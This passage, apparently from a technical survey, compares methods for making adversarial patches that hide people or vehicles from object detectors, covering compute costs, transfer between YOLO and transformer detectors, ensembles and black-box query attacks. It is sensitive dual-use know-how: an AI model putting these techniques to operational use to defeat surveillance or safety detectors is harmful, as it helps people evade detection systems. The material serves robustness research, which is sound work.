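where xᵢ is the patch after i steps, ∇L is the gradient from the detector, α is the step size, β sets the amount of noise and ε is fresh random noise. The loss L here rises as the detector fails, so the formula adds the gradient instead of subtracting it. With an invented β of 0.01 and no gradient, ten steps would leave 95% of the original pattern, mixed with noise of standard deviation 0.31. The search would stay fairly close to its starting point.

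The published formula for working back has the same form. It contains the detector's gradient but no trained denoising network, so the two formulas together describe a gradient search with added noise rather than ordinary diffusion. Each step of both formulas needs a forward and backward pass through the detector, although Li and colleagues contrast their method with older ones that need many such passes. If AdvDenoise saves passes, it is probably because it starts each search near a patch that already works.

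They timed AdvDenoise and four other methods on a server with four RTX 3090 graphics cards. AdvPatch is the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, FCA and DTA are camouflage patterns for vehicles, and AdvShadow imitates shadows. SSIM measures how similar the patch looks to the clean image, and is 1 when the two are identical. The time for each patch after the first is the time for 100 patches minus the time for the first, divided by 99. For AdvDenoise this is (210 − 3.7) / 99, or about 2.1 hours.

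| Method | ASR | SSIM | First patch | 100 patches | Each later patch | Cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 56.78% | 0.12 | 3.5 h | 348 h | 3.5 h | $3,920 |
| FCA | 79.66% | 0.59 | 4.2 h | 400 h | 4.0 h | $4,510 |
| DTA | 80.29% | 0.54 | 4.5 h | 370 h | 3.7 h | $4,170 |
| AdvShadow | 85.28% | 0.78 | 4.1 h | 405 h | 4.0 h | $4,570 |
| AdvDenoise | 82.49% | 0.66 | 3.7 h | 210 h | 2.1 h | $2,370 |

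The paper's headline figure, a 48% time saving, compares AdvDenoise with AdvShadow, the slowest method for 100 patches. Compared with AdvPatch, the fastest of the four, the saving is 40%. AdvDenoise takes slightly longer than AdvPatch to make one patch, but less time to make two or more (5.8 hours for two, against 7.0). AdvPatch optimises its patches iteratively, so Li and colleagues are mistaken when they suggest that it makes its first patch faster because it needs no iterative optimisation.

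Li and colleagues calculated the dollar figures from the hours and Amazon's cloud prices. Every row works out at about $11.30 per hour, so the dollar figures add no evidence beyond the hours. In a set of 100, each AdvDenoise patch costs about $24, compared with $39 for AdvPatch.

AdvDenoise's saving is much smaller than the elevenfold one Lee and colleagues reported for IPG, partly because the baseline runs in the AdvDenoise comparison were much shorter. Each later AdvDenoise patch took 2.1 hours, or about 8.3 card-hours if that figure is for the whole server. An IPG patch trained on 550 images took 4.5 hours on one newer card. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods directly, but 2.1 hours is not an especially short time per patch.

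The ratio of optimisation times for later and first patches may be more informative than the hours. A later AdvDenoise patch took 56% as long as the first, which suggests how much time a good starting point can save. This ratio is within the range assumed for fine-tuned mixtures of old patches, but AdvDenoise had a better start than those mixtures would because its starting patch already fooled the detector.

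### What AdvDenoise gives up

AdvDenoise's ASR is 26 points higher than AdvPatch's and 2.8 points lower than AdvShadow's. Its exact strength depends on a setting called the guidance scale, which trades resemblance to the clean image for attack strength. Li and colleagues used 6.0 for the main comparison. They also tested other values:

| Guidance scale | ASR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 58.30% | 0.90 |
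| 4.0 | 76.41% | 0.78 |
| 6.0 | 82.49% | 0.66 |
| 9.0 | 85.36% | 0.44 |
| 10.0 | 85.48% | 0.39 |

At 4.0, AdvDenoise has the same SSIM as AdvShadow, but its ASR is nine points lower. At 9.0, it matches AdvShadow's ASR but has a much lower SSIM. A tester who doesn't need an inconspicuous patch can therefore get the saving without losing ASR.

Li and colleagues describe 82.49% as a peak and give no separate results for the other patches in the set of 100. Later patches could be weaker, and many could be near-copies of a working patch, since the search stays close to it. Time per patch is a poor measure of efficiency if 100 patches reveal few more weaknesses in a detector than one would.

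The comparison also has no control patch. The ASR counts only vehicles that the detector found before the attack, but it includes those the detector then missed because the pattern covered them. This could raise the ASR more for some of the five methods than for others if their patterns cover different parts of the vehicle.

### A generator that draws a patch for each scene

AdvDenoise still needs the detector's gradient for every new patch, but the generator trained in *DynamicPAE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does not. It takes an image of the scene and produces a patch for it in about 11 milliseconds on a laptop graphics card. Using these patches physically would require a camera and a screen, because a printed patch cannot change with the scene, but a tester can paste them into images with software.

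With ordinary training, the generator produced almost the same patch for every scene, and the patches were even identical across four different target detectors. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the random transformations in EoT, which make the gradient vary far more than the differences between scenes do, so the generator learns one pattern that works on average. Each new patch takes almost no extra computation, but the generator has little advantage over an ordinary universal patch because its patches are nearly all the same.

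Their solution was to give the generator a second task, which is to redraw the part of the image that the patch covers. The combined loss is

L = λL_attack + (1 − λ)αL_copy

L_copy measures how much the patched image differs from the original, α balances the two terms, and λ sets the importance of the attack. In every batch, a quarter of the examples have λ = 0 (pure copying), a quarter have λ = 1 (pure attack) and the rest have random values in between. Copying encourages the generator to use the content of each scene, since the correct output depends directly on it. With the copying task added, the patches varied with people's clothing and posture, even at λ = 1.

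To measure how much computation the generator saves, Hu and colleagues also optimised a separate patch for each COCO image by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels. They divided the image passes in different ways, either averaging the gradient over several random transformations before each step or taking more steps with fewer transformations. The table gives the results for YOLOv5s, which had an AP of 79.0% on clean images.

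| Image passes per patch | Transformations per step × steps | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 × 128 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 4 × 128 | 38.1% |
| 512 | 1 × 512 | 38.0% |
| 2,048 | 16 × 128 | 29.0% |
| 2,048 | 4 × 512 | 27.5% |
| 2,048 | 1 × 2,048 | 27.0% |

The total number of passes matters much more than how the attacker divides them. Taking more noisy steps works as well as averaging, or slightly better. The table also shows how much computation EoT adds. In a separate test on INRIA without random changes, only 32 passes brought AP down to 11.5%.

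After 0.7 hours of training, the generator lowered AP on COCO to 28.8%, about the same as PGD with 2,048 passes per image. The closest PGD result (29.0%) took 230 seconds for a batch of 32 images, or 7.2 seconds each. The generator needed less than a tenth of a second for the whole batch. Its training time therefore pays for itself after about

N = 2,520 s / 7.2 s = 350 images

Hu and colleagues trained the generator on a faster GPU than the one they used for PGD, so on equal hardware it would take somewhat more images to justify training a generator. The 288 INRIA test images might not be enough, but several thousand clearly would be.

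They also compared training times on YOLOv5s and COCO with T-SEA, which optimises pixels, and with NAP. All three methods ran on one A800 card.

| Method | AP after 1/32 of the run | AP after 1/8 of the run | AP after the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 58.9% (0.7 h) | 53.0% (2.7 h) | 47.9% (21.6 h) |
| NAP | 44.8% (0.2 h) | 39.8% (1.0 h) | 39.6% (7.8 h) |
| DynamicPAE | 28.8% (0.7 h) | 19.1% (2.8 h) | 14.7% (22.6 h) |

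DynamicPAE was stronger after 42 minutes than the others were after their full runs. But it can adapt its patch to each image, while T-SEA and NAP each have to find one patch for all images, so these times do not show that a generator learns the same task faster.

Comparing T-SEA with NAP comes closer to testing that idea, because both produce one universal patch. NAP's patch was stronger after about 12 minutes than T-SEA's was after almost 22 hours, and NAP's hardly improved after the first hour. Searching a generator's inputs can therefore be much faster than optimising pixels, but it did not always give the stronger patch. On YOLOv8n and YOLOv5m, T-SEA lowered AP on COCO to 60.4% and 56.5%, while NAP lowered it only to 71.0% and 68.7%.

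Little of DynamicPAE's effect comes from the patch covering people. The patches in these tests were small, and random noise of the same size lowered YOLOv5s's score only to 75.7%. On the transformer detector RT-DETR-L, T-SEA and NAP were hardly better than noise (93.3% against 93.4%), while DynamicPAE at λ = 1 lowered the score to 57.3%.

Hu and colleagues trained the generator only on COCO, but it also worked on INRIA without further training, lowering the AP of YOLOv5s to 13.9%, compared with 85.1% for noise. They trained a separate generator for each detector, however, so a tester with a new detector should expect to train another generator.

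### Natural-looking patches

Researchers usually use generative models to make patches look natural, and saving computation is secondary. NAP searches a GAN's inputs, while newer methods use diffusion models. *AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the image generator Stable Diffusion random noise and a text prompt such as "a dog, 8k", and Stable Diffusion generates a picture of a dog. The method then adjusts the noise and one of the internal inputs that guide the generation until the picture hides people from the detector.

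Drawing one patch this way takes 20 denoising steps, each with its own pass through a large network. Sending the gradient back through all 20 would take a lot of memory and computation. Miao and colleagues therefore treat the network's output as constant in every step except the first, so the gradient passes back through the network only once. This makes the gradient approximate but removes most of the extra backward computation.

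AdvLogo needs as many image passes as an ordinary run of 100 epochs. It trains for 20 epochs on INRIA's 614 images and updates the patch five times on each batch, which makes 20 × 5 × 614 = 61,400 passes. It also runs 20 denoising steps for every new version of the patch. Trying a different subject requires another run, and the choice of subject affects how strong the patch is. Against YOLOv2, the detector used for training, "a tree, 8k" gave a stronger patch than the dog (31.21% mAP versus 37.60%), but it was weaker on the other six detectors (54.00% versus 44.13% on average).

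DiffPatch can take even more computation. It starts from a picture the attacker chooses and first finds the noise and settings from which Stable Diffusion can redraw it. It then adjusts a half-noised version of the picture for up to 200 epochs on INRIA, or 122,800 image passes. With 32 images per batch, this produces about 4,000 versions of the patch, each drawn in 25 denoising steps, for a total of about 100,000 steps. DiffPatch leaves the denoising network out of the gradient calculation altogether, but still runs it to draw each version.

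The main DiffPatch results use two rounds of optimisation, which doubles these numbers. Wang and colleagues compared one round with two on four detectors, and the second round raised the ASR by only 1.2 to 4.3 points. It also made the patches look less like the original picture, and keeping that resemblance is the method's main purpose.

### How much strength a natural appearance costs

AdvLogo has the most direct comparison with ordinary patches. Miao and colleagues used AdvLogo, NAP and the 2019 method to make patches against seven detectors, then tested every patch on all seven. They treated each detector's output on clean images as the ground truth, so clean mAP is 100%. The table gives averages over the seven target detectors. The last row gives the result for a picture of a dog that Stable Diffusion generated with no optimisation.

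| Patch | mAP on the target detector | mAP on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 13.0% | 46.8% |
| AdvLogo | 34.5% | 47.9% |
| NAP | 57.4% | 60.0% |
| Unoptimised dog | 73.0% | – |

An ordinary picture of a dog, used as a patch, already lowers mAP by 27 points. After subtracting that baseline, AdvLogo has 64% of the 2019 method's effect on the target detector, and NAP has 26%. AdvLogo is almost as strong as the 2019 method on detectors that the optimiser did not use, so a natural appearance weakens the patch mainly in white-box tests.

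Part of NAP's weakness in this comparison seems to come from poor optimisation. The NAP patch made against YOLOv5 lowered that detector's score only to 70.10%, while the one made against Faster R-CNN lowered it to 50.80%. The generator could therefore produce a much stronger patch against YOLOv5 than the search on YOLOv5 found.

NAP also did far better in the DiffPatch study, where its patch lowered YOLOv4-tiny's AP on INRIA to 13.7%, compared with 57.58% in the AdvLogo study. DiffPatch reached 9.2%. The two studies may have used different settings and ways of counting, but a gap of 44 points makes it hard to treat either NAP figure as a measure of how much a natural appearance weakens a patch.

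Wang and colleagues report that DiffPatch rivals or surpasses ordinary patches, but their comparison favours it. On YOLOv4-tiny, DiffPatch had an ASR of 79.1%, compared with 69.0% for the 2019 method. The DiffPatch patch had been optimised against YOLOv4-tiny, while the 2019 method's patch had been optimised against YOLOv2, which was not among the eleven detectors tested.

DiffPatch had an average ASR of 60.0% on its target across the eleven detectors, compared with 26.7% for the original picture without optimisation and 18.8% for plain grey, which served as controls. Most of the effect therefore comes from the optimisation. The transformer DETR was an exception, with 46.5% for DiffPatch and 34.4% for grey.

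Miao and colleagues also tried Segment and Complete, a defence that finds patches in an image and removes them. It raised the average mAP on the other six detectors by up to 19.37 points for patches from the 2019 method, but by at most 1.20 points for AdvLogo's natural-looking patches. Testing such a defence only on ordinary patches can make it look much more effective than it is, which may justify the extra computation for natural-looking ones.

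## Attacking an unseen detector with one surrogate model

Patches optimised on a surrogate model work better against some unseen detectors than others. Researchers usually address this by optimising against several detectors at once, which multiplies the computation. In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to get the same benefit from a single detector by varying it during optimisation. Averaged over eight surrogates, their method lowered mean average precision (mAP) on unseen detectors to 25%, compared with 47% for the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues. However, each run lasts 1,000 epochs, and the choice of surrogate affected the result more than the choice of method did.

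### What an ensemble costs

An attack on an ensemble of K detectors minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K

Each detector needs its own passes over the images, so the time grows roughly in proportion to K. Memory grows too if the program holds all the detectors' intermediate results at once. Running the detectors one after another and adding up their gradients avoids most of this extra memory use but saves no time.

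Measurements roughly agree with this. The attack in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) took 0.5 seconds per query on one RTX 3090 with two surrogate detectors and 1 second with five. It changes the whole image and also queries the target, so the absolute times do not apply to patches.

The weights are a further difficulty. If one detector is much easier to fool, the optimiser can lower the total loss by working on that one and neglecting the rest. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, therefore adjust the weights during the run:

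min over p, max over w: Σ wᵢLᵢ − (γ/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. In each round, the program first changes the patch p to lower the weighted loss, then changes the weights to raise that loss, which shifts weight to the detectors that still find people. The second term pulls the weights back towards equal values. With γ = 0 the attack concentrates on the most resistant detector, and with a very large γ the weighted loss becomes a plain average over the detectors.

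If two detectors have equal weights and losses of 0.8 and 0.4, one update with Tan and colleagues' step size of 0.78 moves the weights to about 0.66 and 0.34. The update itself takes almost no computation, because the gradient for each weight is that detector's loss.

Adjusting the weights automatically can save whole runs. Tan and colleagues tried five sets of fixed weights for an ensemble of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. One run did not converge, and the others overfitted. For YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which are more alike, a plain average worked almost as well as the adjusted weights.

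They tested the patches on two detectors that were not in any of the ensembles. The table gives average precision (AP) for people on INRIA. Without a patch, AP was 94.60% for YOLOv4 and 90.53% for this version of Faster R-CNN.

| Detectors used to make the patch | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 91.67% | 83.37% |
| YOLOv2 | 49.49% | 73.83% |
| YOLOv3 | 84.97% | 85.82% |
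| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 86.61% | 78.16% |
| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 44.05% | 71.98% |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 74.23% | 73.48% |
| All three | 70.85% | 74.95% |

Combining two poor surrogates, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, gave a better patch than either alone. But YOLOv2 by itself beat the three-detector ensemble on both targets, with a third of the image passes per epoch. Adding YOLOv3 to YOLOv2 doubled the passes and gained 5.4 points on YOLOv4 and 1.9 on Faster R-CNN. Tan and colleagues tried no ensembles larger than three because of limited computing power, so they did not test whether using many detectors would make up for choosing poor ones.

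Zhu and colleagues' April 2026 method for driving scenes, which uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. It reduces the weight of whichever detector has the larger loss, to stop that detector from dominating. Removing this adjustment raised mAP by at most 0.4 points, so it made little difference.

On SSD, the one detector left out of the optimisation, mAP on COCO was 56.89% with a grey patch and 32.08% with the two-detector patch. Adding SSD to the ensemble lowered its mAP only slightly further, to 30.65%, so the two-detector patch achieved about 95% of the three-detector patch's reduction. Measured in image passes, the third detector would have increased the computation by half, though Zhu and colleagues give no run times.

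### How T-SEA varies one detector

Huang and colleagues build on the similarity between optimising a patch and training a neural network. A network trained on too few images memorises their details and does badly on new ones. Similarly, a patch optimised on one detector may exploit quirks that other detectors lack.

They support the analogy with a standard bound from learning theory:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(log c + log(1/σ)) / N]

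Here N is the number of training samples, c measures the complexity of what the optimiser can produce, and the bound holds with probability 1 − σ. For a patch, each sample is a pair of an image and a detector, so the gap between old and new cases should shrink with more images, more detectors or a simpler patch. However, the bound assumes that samples are drawn independently from the population of interest. Altered copies of one detector are not a random sample of all detectors, so the formula motivates the method but does not guarantee that it will work.

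T-SEA varies all three parts of the attack:

- **Images.** The program flips, crops and slightly rotates the photographs and changes their colours. It then has to find the people again before pasting the patch, which adds a forward pass for each image.
- **Detector.** A technique called ShakeDrop randomly changes the strength of the network's residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add a correction F(z) to their input z.
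- **Patch.** In nine cases out of ten, the program hides part of the patch under a grey square with sides 40% as long as the patch's. The optimiser then cannot rely on any single spot.

ShakeDrop replaces the usual output of a block, z + F(z), with

z + (β + α − αβ) × F(z)

where β is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is a random number between 0 and 2. If β is 1, the factor in brackets is 1 and the block works normally. If β is 0, the factor is α, so the correction may disappear, double or land anywhere in between. Each image still passes through only one version of the detector at a time, so this imitation of an ensemble adds no image passes.

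Huang and colleagues also changed two settings of the 2019 method. They replaced its learning-rate rule, which could cut the rate sharply when progress paused, with one that lowers it more steadily. They trained with the patch's length set to 0.15 of the person's box instead of 0.20, which favoured larger shapes that survive shrinking.

### Results on eight detectors

The researchers trained a patch on each of eight detectors and tested every patch on all eight. Training on INRIA lasted at most 1,000 epochs, or 614,000 image passes. Clean mAP is again 100% by definition.

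| Surrogate | 2019 method, same detector | T-SEA, same detector | 2019 method, other seven | T-SEA, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66% | 1.73% | 36.46% | 9.16% |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89% | 5.76% | 57.19% | 40.28% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 1.39% | 0.51% | 61.83% | 47.93% |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67% | 4.22% | 36.17% | 14.18% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.50% | 4.11% | 55.90% | 42.35% |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39% | 1.37% | 48.25% | 19.59% |
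| Faster R-CNN | 8.62% | 3.08% | 26.75% | 10.91% |
| SSD | 15.10% | 5.13% | 51.61% | 19.29% |
| Average | 11.5% | 3.2% | 46.8% | 25.5% |

T-SEA was stronger in every row, on both the surrogate and the unseen detectors. Grey patches left mAP between 62% and 82%, so covering people explains only a small part of the best results.

Much of the improvement came from the two changed settings, which add no image passes. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, those settings alone lowered the average on the other seven detectors from 36.46% to 16.59%, or 73% of the total reduction. The imitation ensemble's three kinds of variation lowered it further, to 9.16%.

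Huang and colleagues tested the three variations separately on YOLOv5:

| Variation | YOLOv5 | Other seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.39% | 48.25% |
| Images | 18.47% | 42.42% |
| Detector (ShakeDrop) | 12.54% | 39.40% |
| Patch (grey square) | 6.80% | 32.54% |
| All three | 1.37% | 19.59% |

Hiding part of the patch, the simplest of the three, helped most. However, the first row is labelled as including the two improved settings, but its figures are identical to those of the unmodified 2019 method in the main results. If the figures are right and the label is wrong, the last row's gain could include the effect of the new settings.

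The optimiser also matters. Replacing Adam with the basic iterative method (BIM), a simple gradient attack, lowered the 2019 method's average on the other seven detectors from 48.25% to 32.93%, a drop about as large as the one from hiding part of the patch. T-SEA's results depended less on the optimiser, ranging from 15.43% to 19.59% across the five tested.

### The missing comparison with a real ensemble

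Huang and colleagues say that ensembles take a lot of time and computation, but they did not run one and give no running times. A fair test would give each method the same number of image passes, for example 1,000 epochs on one detector, 500 on two or 125 on eight.

*MVPatch* (2023) used an ensemble of five separate YOLO detectors and tested its patches on the same eight models as T-SEA. Only YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD were unseen, so an average over all eight would mostly measure white-box strength.

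Zhu and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They trained a T-SEA patch on YOLOv5 and tested it on SSD, where mAP on COCO was 40.06%, compared with 32.08% for their own two-detector patch. The 2019 method, also trained on YOLOv5 alone, lowered mAP further than T-SEA did, to 37.47%, and was stronger than T-SEA on all three detectors and both datasets in their study. Huang and colleagues had found a large advantage for T-SEA. They attacked only people, while Zhu and colleagues calculated mAP over all object classes, which may partly explain the disagreement.

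A real ensemble also does not have to run every detector at every step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers and drew four models at random from a pool of 20 for each step. With one common attack, the average success rate on unseen models was 88.4%, compared with 72.6% with four fixed models and 93.2% with all 20 at once. Random selection kept about three quarters of the full ensemble's gain over four fixed models, using a fifth of the full ensemble's time and memory.

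In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues still used three models per step but drew them from a pool of four instead of always using the same three. This raised the success rate from 30.8% to 35.1%. Using all four at every step raised it only to 35.2%, which suggests that changing the models between steps matters more than having more of them in each step.

The same idea could work for patches. A run that used a different real detector for each batch would need as many image passes as T-SEA, without simulating new detectors by disturbing one. Yang and colleagues attacked single images in ten steps, so their percentages may not apply to a universal patch. But their results weaken the argument that an ensemble must take a lot of compute. T-SEA's remaining advantage is that the attacker has to find only one suitable detector.

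### Does a larger surrogate pay?

Finding that one detector is not easy. In the T-SEA results, average mAP on unseen detectors ranged from 9% with YOLOv2 as the surrogate to 48% with YOLOv3-tiny. The surrogate's size explains some of this variation. Across the six detectors other than YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny, the patch trained on YOLOv4 lowered average mAP to 13.8%, while the patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny lowered it to 40.9%. The equivalent figures for YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny are 41.1% and 48.1%.

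Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested this on a larger scale in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*. They made ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tried all 280 on every detector. They optimised each patch for 100 epochs on INRIA. Patches made on larger models usually transferred better than those made on smaller models in the same family.

The model family mattered as well. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the best surrogates and among the most resistant targets. RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models were the worst surrogates. Patches made on most other families worked better against YOLO-NAS than patches made on YOLO-NAS itself, so access to the target's weights does not guarantee the strongest attack.

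These comparisons hold the number of epochs constant, not the computing time, and each pass through a large detector takes longer. If a large model takes five times as long per pass as a small one, the attacker could use the same time to optimise the patch against five small detectors, or against one small detector for five times as many epochs. Bayer and colleagues did not compare these options. Their results support using a large surrogate for a patch that will be used in many tests, because the extra time is needed only once, but they do not show that a large surrogate is the best use of a fixed amount of computing time.

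Another way to improve a surrogate is to train it to resist patches first. In some of the tests in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, patches optimised against a YOLOv10 hardened this way had a stronger average effect on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors than patches optimised against the original. One patch took about 3.5 hours on an RTX 4090. Hardening the detector took another 100 epochs on COCO's roughly 117,000 training images, or 11.7 million passes, about 127 times as many as the patch needed. Hardening a surrogate therefore only makes sense if the hardened detector already exists or will be used for many patches.

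A classifier is a poor surrogate for a detector. When *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applied patches made for image classifiers to Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 through YOLOv11, mAP fell by only 3 to 4.4 points.

### Newer YOLO versions and transformers

Good transfer among older detectors is weak evidence of transfer to newer ones. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) put published patches made on YOLOv2 onto computer-generated clothing seen from raised cameras. With the T-SEA patch, YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n still found between 94% and 98% of people. The setting was hard even without transfer, since the patch's success rate on YOLOv2 itself was only 46%, compared with 13% to 17% for plain and random patterns, but almost none of that effect transferred to the newer models.

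The *AdvSerial* pattern, also made on YOLOv2, transferred better. YOLOv8n detected 64% of people and YOLOv10n 67%, but YOLOv12n detected 92%. Mosaics from *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* also transferred unevenly across YOLO versions. They lowered AP by about 0.37 on average compared with unoptimised mosaics, but by only 0.18 on YOLOv9e and 0.27 on YOLOv12n.

Starting from a recent surrogate helps if the patch is large enough. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) tested patches made on YOLO11m, unchanged, against YOLO12m and YOLO26m. They transferred, but less well as they got smaller. At 10 by 10 pixels, the score fell to about 21% on YOLO12m and 46% on YOLO26m, too low for much practical use.

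Results for transformer detectors conflict. Bayer and colleagues found RT-DETR a poor surrogate, but in *AdvSerial*, patterns made on another transformer, D-DETR, had success rates of about 74% on YOLO detectors. Patterns made on YOLO detectors did worse against D-DETR, with success rates between 16% and 62%. D-DETR was not always the better surrogate, since a YOLOv5 pattern reached 87% on YOLOv2. It also needs about ten times as much arithmetic per image as the small YOLOv5n.

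The same study reports success rates of only 4% to 30% for YOLO patterns on Faster R-CNN, but elsewhere gives 79% for its YOLOv2 pattern on that detector. It does not explain the difference, so the evidence on transfer between these two types of detector is weak. T-SEA is also limited because one of its three variations, ShakeDrop, does not apply directly to transformers, although the other two do.

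### Whether one surrogate saves computation

T-SEA takes less time than an ensemble trained for the same number of epochs. But its longer run uses up much of that saving, since its 614,000 passes would be enough to train a patch on ten detectors for 100 epochs. The run would take about 4.4 hours at the 26 milliseconds per pass that Pavlitskaya and colleagues needed for YOLOv3, plus the time for the extra forward passes that find people.

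Runs with a single surrogate can be shorter. Yan and colleagues' April 2026 method takes 25 epochs, or 15,350 passes on INRIA. They made patches on eight detectors, including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and tested every pairing of surrogate and target. Average mAP was 10.4% when the surrogate and target were the same and 16.4% when they differed. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which axis shows the target, but this doesn't affect these averages.

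Yan and colleagues' patch gave a lower average mAP on unseen detectors than T-SEA's 25.5%, with a fortieth of the passes. This does not show that the shorter run is better, because the two studies used different detectors and image sizes, and Yan and colleagues included no control patch. The comparison is also less favourable to them on the surrogate, YOLOv5. They lowered its mAP to 6.19% and list T-SEA at 8.76%, but the T-SEA paper reports 1.37%.

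Using one surrogate most clearly saves computation when a tester wants to check several detectors with one patch. The T-SEA patch made on YOLOv2 lowered the other seven detectors to 9.16% on average, while the 2019 method reached 12.4% with a separate patch optimised on each of the seven. This result depends on the choice of surrogate, since a T-SEA patch made on YOLOv3-tiny would have left the average at 48%. Making full T-SEA patches on all eight detectors to find the best surrogate would cancel the saving. Short trial runs on each candidate, followed by one long run on the best, would take far less computation. Eight trials of 25 epochs would add a fifth to the length of the main run, but they would identify the best surrogate only if the ranking after 25 epochs predicts the final ranking.

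## Attacks without gradients: cost counted in detector queries

Even T-SEA needs one detector whose gradients the attacker can compute. Without one, an attacker can still send images to the target, read the boxes and scores it returns, and adjust the patch by trial and error. Each image sent is a query, and the effort is measured in queries instead of image passes. Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, allowed 110,000 queries for one universal patch, which lowered Tiny-YOLOv3's AP for persons from 100% to 23.2%. Tiny-YOLOv3 is a small detector. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, needed a median of 1,079 queries against YOLOv5, but they made a new patch for every photograph. The two counts are not comparable, and the first probably leaves out most of the detector's computation.

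### What a query costs

A query takes one forward pass. According to Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, the backward pass in ordinary training typically takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Roughly half of the backward pass goes into gradients for the network's weights, which a patch attack does not need. A query therefore takes about half the computation of an image pass, which runs both forward and backward, if the attack skips those gradients, and about a third if it computes them anyway.

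A detector query gives an attacker far less information than a backward pass, which shows how every patch pixel affects the loss. The query returns scores for one version of the patch, and only for the boxes that survive the detector's filtering. A white-box attack can also use the thousands of raw candidates produced before filtering.

Queries may limit an attack more than computing time does, because a service can charge for each one or answer slowly, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Their example is an image classifier that cost $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, 110,000 queries would cost about $260 and a million about $2,400.

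### Estimating a direction from scores

The simplest way to replace the gradient is to adjust one pixel value slightly, see how the score changes, and repeat for all the others. *ZOO* (2017), an early attack on classifiers, notes that this makes each update very slow on large images. For a 64-by-64-pixel patch, raising and lowering every colour value in turn would take 24,576 queries per update.

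Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once, in random directions, and weight each direction by the resulting score:

g = (1 / nσ) × Σ F(p + σεᵢ) εᵢ

p ← p − αg

Here p is the current patch, F is the loss, εᵢ is a list of random numbers as long as the patch, σ is the size of the trial change, n is the number of trials and α is the step size. This is essentially the method in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, with a minus sign because the attacker wants to reduce the loss.

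Suppose a patch has only two pixel values and σ is 0.1. Raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 gives a detection score of 0.86, and the opposite change gives 0.94. The estimate g is then (−0.4, 0.4), so the update raises the first value and lowers the second. Testing both a change and its opposite makes the estimate less noisy. But these two queries don't measure the effect of raising both values together, which would take another pair of queries.

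An attacker limited to L queries, who uses N queries per gradient estimate, can make L/N updates. Using more queries per estimate improves the direction of each update but leaves fewer updates. Ilyas and colleagues used NES to make an ImageNet classifier return a chosen wrong label by changing the whole image faintly. They succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label, without a score, the median rose to 2.7 million.

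### Why searching fewer dimensions helps

According to *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the main part of the squared error in such gradient estimates is proportional to d/b, where d is the number of values searched and b is the number of random directions. The error is measured relative to the squared length of the true gradient.

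For a patch of 128 by 128 pixels, d is 49,152. With 110 directions, d/b is about 450, so a single estimate is almost entirely noise. If the attacker searches only 120 values, d/b is about 1.1. The noise in the larger search still averages out over many updates, but each step has to be small.

The number of values in a patch can overstate how hard the patch is to optimise. Salimans and colleagues point out that duplicating every input to a simple model doubles its parameters without making the problem harder. Neighbouring pixels in a patch often work best with similar colours, so a search that changes whole blocks of pixels together may need far fewer queries than the total of 49,152 values would suggest.

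### Patch of Invisibility: a search over 120 numbers

In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid and Sipper reduced the dimension of the search with BigGAN, a generative network trained on ImageNet photographs that turns 120 numbers into a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. NAP also searches a GAN's inputs, but it uses the detector's gradients, while *Patch of Invisibility* uses an evolution strategy. Each round creates 50 to 110 variants of the current input, generates a patch from each, pastes the patches onto people and uses the detector's scores to update the input. Other terms in the loss keep the picture smooth and recognisable.

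The table gives AP for persons on INRIA. Each black-box attack had a stated budget of 110,000 queries. The figures for *Patch of Invisibility* come from one setting, with 110 variants per round. L-DETR is a lightweight transformer detector.

| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 72.4% | 95.4% |
| Random search over pixels | 79.6% | 79.6% | 73.6% | 67.4% | 88.7% |
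| NES over pixels | 79.7% | 78.2% | 75.7% | 67.2% | 87.7% |
| Random search over GAN inputs | 68.2% | 67.1% | 53.5% | 67.6% | 87.0% |
| Sparse-RS (changes squares of pixels) | 41.6% | 47.1% | 63.0% | 64.0% | 82.2% |
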